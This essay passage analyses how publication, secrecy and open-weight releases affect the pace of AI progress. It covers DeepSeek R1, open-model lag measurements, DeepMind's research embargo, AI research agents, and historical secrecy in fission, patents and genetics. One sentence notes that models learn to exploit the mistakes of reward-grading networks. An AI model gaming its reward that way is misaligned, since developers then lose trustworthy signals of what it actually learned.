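Other researchers built on R1 within weeks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that slow tests had prevented DeepSeek from doing much reinforcement learning on software engineering. By March 2025, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a project called SWE-RL had avoided this problem by scoring each attempted repair against the known correct one. Its model, trained with GRPO, solved 41% of a standard set of software problems, compared with 49% for R1, a far larger model. In May, *DeepDiver* (2025) used GRPO to train a model to search the web, which R1 could not do. A year later, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) built on the algorithm to teach models to use tools in mathematics.

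Reproducing R1's own results took more work, because DeepSeek had not released its training data or code and at first gave few of its settings. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter model to only 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with a model of that size. They reached 50% after several changes and published their code and data as DAPO. So a skilled team needed about two months to fill the gaps in the paper.

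The frontier laboratories had less to learn from R1. OpenAI already had o1 and o3. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Alibaba had previewed one in November. xAI and Anthropic released theirs 30 and 35 days after R1, by Epoch AI's dates, which is probably too soon for either to have started from DeepSeek's paper. For a company already building a reasoning model, the most useful news may have been that R1 needed neither a search through possible steps nor a network to grade them. DeepSeek avoided such networks for reasoning problems because models learn to exploit the networks' mistakes.

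Moonshot published its own account of training a reasoning model in the same month that R1 came out, so without R1 the method would have become public only slightly later. If frontier labs learned something from R1 two months earlier than they otherwise would have, and a twentieth of their progress in those months built on it, then AGI would come three days sooner. The two months and the twentieth are guesses, but evidence for much larger numbers is hard to find.

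R1 did far more to spread the capability. Anyone could download the weights, read the model's full reasoning and use that reasoning to train smaller models. DeepSeek released several such models itself.

### How far open models trail in 2026

To measure the lag, researchers take an open model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the days since then. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on a general index of ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

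Other measurements use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which lead open models by 4.4 months and so can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers only cybersecurity.

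| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several abilities | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | December 2026 | 3 months |
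| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | December 2026 | 6 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek put V4's lag at three to six months, while CAISI found eight. In a 2026 comparison across 17 tests, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The open models' developers had probably trained towards the public tests, deliberately or not.

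The trend in the gap depends just as much on the measure chosen. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. He warned against taking this seriously because the average over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's 93-day gap, measured on that date, supports Dborin's warning. Epoch AI's average has risen from three months in its October 2025 measurement to four.

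Raschka also points out that companies may reach these scores with private models before releasing them, so open models could be further behind the true frontier. None of these figures isolates the effect of publication, because developers of open models also make their own discoveries and can train on the answers of closed models.

### Why Chinese laboratories release their weights

Most of the best open models are now Chinese. Lambert, who used to train open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the Chinese companies, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the most capable AI they can, and that openness was never the Chinese companies' central aim. They began releasing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

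A shortage of chips gives them another reason. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers within days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets a company use computing capacity others have already built. American export controls have therefore probably encouraged Chinese openness, though they weren't designed to.

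The policy also has political support. In the week of K3's announcement, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. Soon afterwards, Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, said it would release the weights of its next one. But companies that publish for practical reasons may stop once they have enough chips and paying customers, especially if they take the lead.

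### The argument that open models delay AGI

The day after Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further investment in AI. onusoz (2026) reposted the text with a curt reply that open sharing speeds up progress. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball later clarified he meant open models slow the advance of the frontier. He thinks they spread AI about as well as closed models do.

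The argument depends on how a laboratory recovers the cost of training. In a June essay excerpted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that companies earn their margins on a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. As an invented example, suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $800 million a month above its running costs while it has no close rival. The company makes $200 million if its lead lasts four months, but if the lead lasts only three, it loses $600 million and may not pay for the next model. A small change in how quickly competitors catch up could therefore matter a lot.

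Lambert agrees with Ball that lower margins slow AI development. Laboratories have less profit to reinvest, and investors value them less, so they can raise less money. Lambert expects this to delay the most transformative AI, but not to ruin OpenAI or Anthropic. Unlike Ball, he welcomes the delay, because it gives society more time and leaves a few companies with less power.

Even a slight fall in investment could delay AGI by more than most publications speed it up. At Lifland's growth rates, if cheap open models slowed the growth in compute from 4.5-fold to fourfold a year without affecting software progress, AGI that had been two years away would arrive nearly four weeks later. That is longer than the roughly 18 days that Muon might have saved.

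So far, though, there is no sign that investment has fallen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release and was still following its earlier projection. R1 had alarmed investors in January 2025, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, but the spending continued. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the previous quarter's, and its first operating profit.

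Ball's supporters can answer that R1 was a poor test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and its Chinese rival GLM-5.3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich. Most of the spending and revenue figures date from before K3, and companies order chips and data centres long in advance, so any effect would take time to appear. Spending might also have grown even faster without open models.

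Still, open models have received little of what customers spend. On one service that passes customers' requests to many models, they accounted for 29% of the text but under 4% of the spending, according to Wing's *Kimi*. Their share of the text had nearly tripled in two months, so this could change. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that open models also cost money to run. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model through one marketplace, most at Moonshot's own price.

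Closed models also put pressure on margins. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes how Meta and SpaceX released competitive closed models at low prices in the same month as K3. Banning open models would not protect OpenAI from that competition. Investors also don't necessarily avoid companies that give their models away. Z.ai, which develops GLM, went public in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July, according to CAISI.

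Competition could also make laboratories spend more. Tunguz (2026) argues that competition usually speeds up innovation, and notes that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models. A company whose lead lasts only a few months has a strong reason to train the next model quickly, if it can still raise the money. The essay *Open-source communism* adds that customers pay for the products and tools around a model, just as Google and Microsoft profit from programming languages that anyone can use. That comparison is weak because a programming language costs far less to develop than a frontier model.

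Open models also give leading laboratories ideas and trained people, which Ball's argument leaves out. Lambert traces one idea from Mamba, the descendant of H3, to an academic design called Gated Delta Networks in late 2024, and then to the attention mechanism in K3. Moonshot says that this and its other improvements made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2. If a leading laboratory could gain that much from Moonshot's publications, the gain would equal eight months of growth at g = 4, or just over three at g = 28. The real gain is surely smaller, because Moonshot was comparing K3 with its own previous model and the leaders have presumably made many of the same improvements. But a gain of even two weeks of growth would cancel half of the four-week delay in the example above.

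Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain from it. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia benefits from having many customers too small to design their own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, and academics such as Artzi, who also works for Google DeepMind, need open models for their research. Tunguz is a venture investor, Mozilla campaigns for openness, and Dborin's company sells computing services for running models. Ball's employer would profit if governments discouraged open models, and arguing that these models slow AI down is a good way to persuade officials who want faster AI. People who want AGI to come later could use the same argument to conclude that laboratories should release more weights.

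## Google DeepMind's embargo: did progress slow when labs published less?

While DeepSeek and Moonshot were releasing their methods, the companies ahead of them were publishing fewer of theirs. If open publication drives progress towards AGI, publishing less should have slowed it. Google is the best company to examine because its rivals had built on so much of its published work. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, later placed an embargo on some papers, so researchers had to wait a fixed period after finishing the work before they could publish it.

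Both a critic and a supporter of DeepMind publishing less expected it to slow progress. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI company, warned that the restrictions would hinder technological advances. An earlier forum post, *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, praised DeepMind for apparently publishing less, on the grounds that private research does less to feed an arms race.

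### What Google changed

Google began restricting publication two years before the embargo became public. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off sharing their work. They had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which reproduces a Washington Post report. Now they could publish findings only after Google had had a chance to use them in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that one motive was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. They certainly had, since GPT is built on the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced.

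Dean described a more flexible version in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a late 2024 interview with Patel. Google publishes some work openly. It puts other work into a product first and publishes a paper later, as it did with low-light photography on its phones. It may never publish work it considers "super critical". Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, did not regret publishing it. He thought Google had probably needed to see what other companies did with such ideas before it understood how big the opportunity was. If he is right, publishing the Transformer eventually sped up Google too, much as news of GPT-3 did.

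In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists and reported that the company had made its rules for publishing research much stricter. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the main points. DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

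ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including a few that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, because it did not want to appear hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research. It acknowledged that its policy had changed and attributed the change to its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI lab.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can exploit AI models, left DeepMind a month before the report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he says that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he managed to publish only by forcing his papers through. His work exposes security flaws that every company needs to know about. DeepMind's rules held back whatever might help a competitor or embarrass Google. Some safety research does both, so the rules did not separate research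 that speeds up AI from research that makes it safer.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI had restricted publication earlier and more completely than Google DeepMind. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. He argued that if AGI will be extremely powerful, giving the technology away makes no sense. OpenAI has since released some models with open weights, but it kept o1's method secret.

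Anthropic was never very open to begin with. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. Before joining Anthropic, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff. They told him that the company publishes safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage, but does not publish its work on training better models. Keeping that work secret also protects Anthropic's business.

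Meta stayed open the longest, releasing the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later Meta was selling a closed model. By late 2026, none of the four companies routinely explained how it trained its best model.

### Counting the papers

Two studies have measured how much companies contribute to AI conferences, where the field publishes most of its peer-reviewed work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted papers that acknowledge company funding. Their share of all papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify papers with at least one author from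 a company. Their share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since.

| | Gnewuch and Ruas | Coakley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | About 49,800 from ten conferences | 56,800 from five conferences |
| Years | 1998–2022 | 2014–2024 |
| What makes it an industry paper | Acknowledges company funding | Has at least one company author |
| Peak | 2020 | 2018–2021 |
| What it misses | NeurIPS, company websites, funding that nobody acknowledged | Journals, workshops, company websites |

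Neither result shows that companies published fewer papers. The five conferences in the second study accepted 5,921 papers in 2020 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number with company authors fell only if their share of the total more than halved. Coakley and colleagues write that fewer industry papers are now appearing, but the share could also have fallen because universities increased their output faster than companies did.

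Both declines also started before Google's rule of February 2023, so neither that rule nor the embargo can have started them. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites, which are quicker and cheaper than conferences. They give Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples. A count of conference papers would miss both, though they differ greatly in what other labs could learn from them. Meta's paper explained how the company built LLaMA, while OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left that information out.

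Neither study covers the embargo, and it would be hard to detect in yearly counts of published papers anyway. Suppose DeepMind finishes 100 strategic papers a year. In the first year of a six-month embargo, it would publish only 50 of them. From the second year on, it would publish 100 a year again, each six months late.

Counting papers also gives each one equal weight, though a few matter far more than the rest. The median industry-funded paper in Gnewuch and Ruas's data has 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with none. A small drop in industry papers could therefore remove more useful ideas than the percentages suggest.

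Meanwhile, the papers that did appear became more open. The proportion of papers reporting experiments that came with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Since 2018, company papers have usually documented their experiments more fully than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that companies now publish mainly what no longer gives them an edge. If so, the decisions that matter are about a small number of papers that nobody outside the companies sees.

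### Capability kept rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model, so it can track the frontier over several years. In late 2025 Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Two months later Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. The pace nearly doubled about a year after OpenAI and Google began to hold back research, and it did not fall during the embargo.

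This rules out a dramatic slowdown, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose a tenth of the software progress at OpenAI and Anthropic used to come from DeepMind papers that now arrive six months late. At Lifland's growth rates, software provides about 55% of the growth in effective compute, so those papers would account for 5.5% of overall progress. The embargo would then set the two companies back by:

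0.055 × 0.5 years ≈ 10 days

Ten days equals 0.4 points on the index. Even if half of their software progress came from those papers, the loss would be about 50 days, or two points, which is less than a single new model can raise the record.

The setback also happens only once. After the first six months, papers arrive at the old rate again, and the rivals stay ten days behind where they would have been.

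If all the leading companies withhold their best ideas, the effect should be larger, but increased spending on compute could hide it. For example, if secrecy cut the growth in software efficiency from 6.3-fold to 5-fold a year while growth in compute rose from 3.6-fold to 4.5-fold, effective compute would still grow about 23-fold a year.

ChatGPT also increased both spending and secrecy, because it made AI look valuable enough to invest in and to hide. In other fields, economists can sometimes study secrecy by comparing similar inventions that did and did not become public. That comparison is hard to make for frontier AI, because nearly all the leading labs became more secretive within a few years.

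There is also little sign that the embargo gave Google the edge it wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates. Three of its engineers blamed the company for neglecting AI's coding ability, and a head start on a few methods evidently did not make up for that.

### What staff take with them

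DeepMind clearly knows that researchers who change employers can take much of the embargoed knowledge with them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that bar some departing staff from working for a rival. For some senior staff, the article reports, the ban lasts a year on paid leave, twice as long as the embargo on papers. California does not enforce such terms, so they mostly restrict people in London.

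In June 2026 Shazeer, who was helping to lead Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Researchers who leave are not allowed to take code or documents, and they still owe their old employer confidentiality. But they know which approaches worked and which wasted six months, and they would find it hard to make decisions at a new laboratory without using that knowledge.

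*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Universities and small companies get almost none of the knowledge these people take with them, because they cannot match the pay. Hiring can therefore replace publication fairly well for the laboratories that determine when AGI arrives, but hardly at all for everyone else. When companies keep hiring one another's staff, secrecy between them may narrow access to AI much more than it delays AGI.

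Zeki also found that DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the fall coincided with tighter publication rules, and its researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Carlini's account shows that the rules drove away at least one person, and the Financial Times found others.

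However, the rules do not explain the whole fall well. Google's first restrictions came in February 2023, just before the quarter with the best ratio. Anthropic and OpenAI did better than DeepMind, with 22 and 5.7 arrivals for every departure, although they are no more open about training. Many researchers were therefore willing to join laboratories that would not let them publish their most valuable work. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, such as cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public.

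The ratio is also a rough measure. Google merged Brain into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023, and transferred staff may have inflated the arrivals, depending on how Zeki counted them. Zeki collected its data in August 2026, before the final quarter had ended. If a laboratory hires the same number of people every year, its ratio will fall as it grows because more people leave a larger staff. The timing suggests that publication rules may have had an effect, but nobody has separated it from the effects of other causes.

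### Research by AI agents

AI systems now do some of the work in AI research, which could also make up for ideas that labs no longer get from one another. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. It says that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

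Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

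These numbers measure activity, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably will not keep up with them. An hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a researcher's. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments may have grown partly because OpenAI had more chips. Still, the company believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the pace to call that same weekend for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

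The use of agents cannot explain why capability rose so fast in 2024 and 2025, since OpenAI's researchers used them only modestly at the start of 2026. It could be masking a slowdown now. Agents also change what a laboratory loses when its rivals stop publishing, because they do much of the work that a rival's released code would have saved, such as writing code, fixing broken experiments and monitoring training runs. High-level planning is still a minimal part of their output, and people decide which ideas to pursue. For now, that makes a paper showing that an unexpected idea works, as ULMFiT did for Radford, harder for agents to replace than a published recipe.

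### Chollet's five to ten years

François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, gave the boldest estimate of the slowdown in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Chollet, who was then working at Google, said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He attributed this partly to secrecy, because OpenAI had caused frontier laboratories to stop publishing, and partly to the excitement over its language models, which had drawn money and people away from other approaches.

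Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay makes sense only if AGI is still a long way off. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, a delay of at least five years means it would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2022. That was before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, so secrecy cannot have caused the delay. If AGI arrives in 2050, it would otherwise have arrived between 2040 and 2045, which nobody can rule out yet.

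Chollet also defines AGI differently, by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by whether it can do most human work. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles called ARC to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. He expected language models to do badly, and at the time of the interview they did, with GPT-4o scoring about 5%.

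Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power, and Chollet called it a surprising and important advance. This counts against his claim, because a closed company had made rapid progress on the ability he thought the field was neglecting. Open research also did well that year. The winning team in a public contest on the same kind of puzzle had to publish its method, and scored 53.5% with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's computing power.

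The size of the delay is the weakest part of the argument. If a quarter of each laboratory's software progress used to come from rivals' papers, those papers accounted for about 14% of all its progress, by the calculation used for the embargo. Receiving those ideas a year late would delay the laboratory by 50 days. For a five-year delay, the ideas would have to arrive 36 years late. Even if all software progress had come from rivals' papers, the ideas would have to arrive nine years late, whereas DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days.

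Chollet could answer that AGI depends on some missing idea, and that the calculation doesn't show how long people will take to find it. That is a fair objection, but it puts the blame on his other reason, the rush into language models, rather than on secrecy, because researchers looking for a different approach could still read one another's work. The five large conferences published twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2020, and most of the experimental ones came with code.

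## Secrecy and disclosure in physics, patents and genetics: measured effects

Economists who study patents, genes and laboratory mice have compared restricted discoveries with similar open ones. No such comparison is possible for frontier AI or nuclear fission, but fission is the best-known case of scientists trying to delay a technology by not publishing.

### Fission, 1939–1940

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. If each split released two or more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and had given his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He expected Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to be looking for the extra neutrons, so on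 2 February 1939 he wrote to him and raised the possibility of keeping the results private.

By mid-March, Joliot-Curie's team and two groups at Columbia University, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's, had found the neutrons. The French published in *Nature* on 18 March. The Columbia groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold them, while Szilard's friends cabled colleagues in Europe to propose that everyone withhold such results. British physicists were willing, but Joliot-Curie refused in early April, partly because his team doubted that everyone would comply and partly because related American results had already reached the press. The Columbia groups then published too.

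On 22 April the French reported about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is lower but still well above one, the minimum for a chain reaction. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had alerted the German authorities, who held their first meeting on uranium on 29 April.

Joliot-Curie's decision to publish is easy to defend if we consider only his own paper, because the Columbia groups were at most a few weeks behind. If all three groups had kept quiet, everyone else would have had to wait, perhaps for some months, until a fourth group found the neutrons. So the answer here changes if we ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what the whole field should do.

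American physicists tried again in 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask the writers to delay publication. No law required this, but many of the papers did not appear until after the war. One, published in 1946, was by Louis Turner of Princeton, who argued at the end of May 1940 that uranium could be turned into a new element that would split easily. That element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb. By July 1940, however, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had given the German army a report with much the same idea, based partly on what American journals had already printed, so withholding Turner's paper gained less than two months on that point.

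In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too.

People who think secrecy made a difference usually cite graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. In 1940 Fermi's group found that very pure graphite worked, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the measurement. Early the next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured German graphite and found it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which they could get only slowly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies later attacked. If the Germans had seen Fermi's measurement, they might have realised that Bothe's graphite was impure.

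The historian Mark Walker disputes this account. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities such as boron could explain Bothe's result, and told the army, which decided that purifying enough graphite would cost more than importing heavy water. In 1942 the army also concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it never paid for a large project. Fermi's figure might have saved the Germans some time, but they probably didn't fail for lack of it.

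### Inventions under wartime secrecy orders

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and from 1941 those who disobeyed could go to prison. It issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, on about one application in 25, for inventions including radar, synthetic rubber and code machines. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to measure how secrecy had affected later inventions.

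Gross compared long secrecy with short, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy and simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. The secrecy orders ended together, so inventors under them who had applied in 1940 or 1941 waited about 2.5 years longer for their patents than others in the same field, while those who applied in 1945 waited hardly any longer. For each year, he compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and age, and looked at how the difference changed over the war. He had records of 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979.

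Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by any later patent, and they had about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross describes a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which people picked up the old ideas again. This fits the one-off setback calculated for DeepMind's embargo.

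He found no effect for companies inside the research programme. They could get permission to show secret inventions to one another, especially to military suppliers, so the people most likely to build on an invention may have known about it all along.

Gross also checked whether the orders kept the technology secret. He took words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and counted how often they appeared elsewhere. Their use in other patents and in books jumped in 1945, when the orders ended. Anyone else who made the same discoveries during the war and applied for a patent would probably have received a secrecy order too. The jump is therefore not good evidence that nobody else had made them, or that the counterfactual lead was several years long.

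The main weakness is the citation record, which lacks the earliest inventions that built on patents from 1940 because the Patent Office began to print citations only in February 1947. Gross compared patents of the same age to limit the problem, and he found a similar pattern when he counted new words in patent titles instead of citations. Besides hiding information, the orders stopped companies from getting patents and often from selling products. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946. Some companies left the affected fields for good or stopped patenting, and small ones were the most likely to do so. These effects have no close equivalent in AI, because a laboratory that chooses to keep a training method secret can still sell the model.

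### Genes that a company owned for two years

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a restriction that left information visible but limited its use. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the whole human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which posted its results online within a day. Celera published a draft in 2001 and stopped. Commercial users needed a licence for Celera's version until the public project had sequenced the same genes again, which took until 2003. Academics could use it free for non-commercial research.

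Of the 27,882 genes in the data, 1,682 were under Celera's terms for one or two years. Williams made three comparisons:

1. She compared Celera's genes with others first read in 2001. By 2009 Celera's had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3% of them were in use in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%.
2. She followed the same genes over time. Research on them increased in the first year after they became free to use.
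3. She compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003.

The study's main weakness is that the public project targeted medically important genes first, and Celera's genes were less promising on average. The first comparison therefore probably overstates the loss of later research and products. Williams controlled for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001 and estimated the loss at 20–30%. The third comparison avoids most of the problem, because the number of earlier papers did not predict which Celera genes became free first.

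In that comparison, scientists soon published as many papers a year on the later group as on the earlier one, but their knowledge of the later group stayed behind by an amount consistent with losing exactly one year of research. Although the samples are too small to establish the figure precisely, it suggests that c in the second formula is close to one for research on a single gene, because nearly all of that research builds on the gene's sequence. For biology as a whole, c would be far smaller, since Celera had only 6% of the genes and researchers could work on others.

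Celera may have sped up genetics overall, although Williams did not try to measure this. The public project had aimed to finish in 2005. After Celera announced its plan, the project moved the date to 2003 and decided to release an early draft. Competition from a company that restricted its data may therefore have brought the whole genome forward by up to two years.

### Mice that became easier to get

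The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and set strict terms for academics who used them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that lifted most of these restrictions. Instead of buying costly licences and reporting to DuPont every year, researchers now filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

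Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared 130 papers that had introduced mice of these two kinds with 2,041 papers on mice that the agreements did not cover. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a good record of who used each one. The comparison allowed for the age of each paper and for general trends in citation. Counting the year of the agreement as the first, Murray and colleagues found these changes:

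| Citations to the newly accessible mice | Change |
|---|---|
| All, from year 3 | +30% |
| Years 3 to 5 | +22% |
| Year 6 onwards | +43% |
| From senior scientists who had not cited that mouse before | +38% |
| From senior scientists who had | +13%, not statistically significant |

The newcomers also took the research in new directions. The number of keywords not previously linked to a given mouse rose by 26%, while the use of old keywords did not change significantly.

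The effect also depended on the type of restriction. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and once they were available, citations in basic research journals more than doubled. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed further licences for practical applications, and after the agreement only citations in applied journals increased.

Few mice were affected, especially for Cre-lox, with 28 papers. DuPont and the institutes might also have signed the agreements when interest in these mice was about to rise anyway, though Murray and colleagues found no significant increase beforehand. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although a common defence of restrictions is that people will invent less if they have to share.

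### Patent libraries and the 18-month rule

Two further groups of studies examine what happens when people get easier or earlier access to information that was going to be public anyway.

Before the internet, an American inventor who wanted to search the full patent collection had to visit the Patent Office near Washington or one of a few libraries with copies, or use an agent. Between 1975 and 1997, the office expanded the library network until every state had at least one patent library. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compares the areas around 45 new patent libraries with those around 267 other libraries in the same states that held government documents but not patents. Over the five years after a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles of it produced 18% more patents than the comparison predicted, or about 3.2 additional patents a year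 per 100,000 people. Other versions of the analysis gave increases of 8–20%. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away.

The extra patents mostly used words that were new to the area but not to the country, as one would expect if inventors were reading about ideas from elsewhere. The effect was largest in chemistry, where patents contain the most usable detail. In an earlier version of the paper, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) found that the effect disappeared once the internet arrived.

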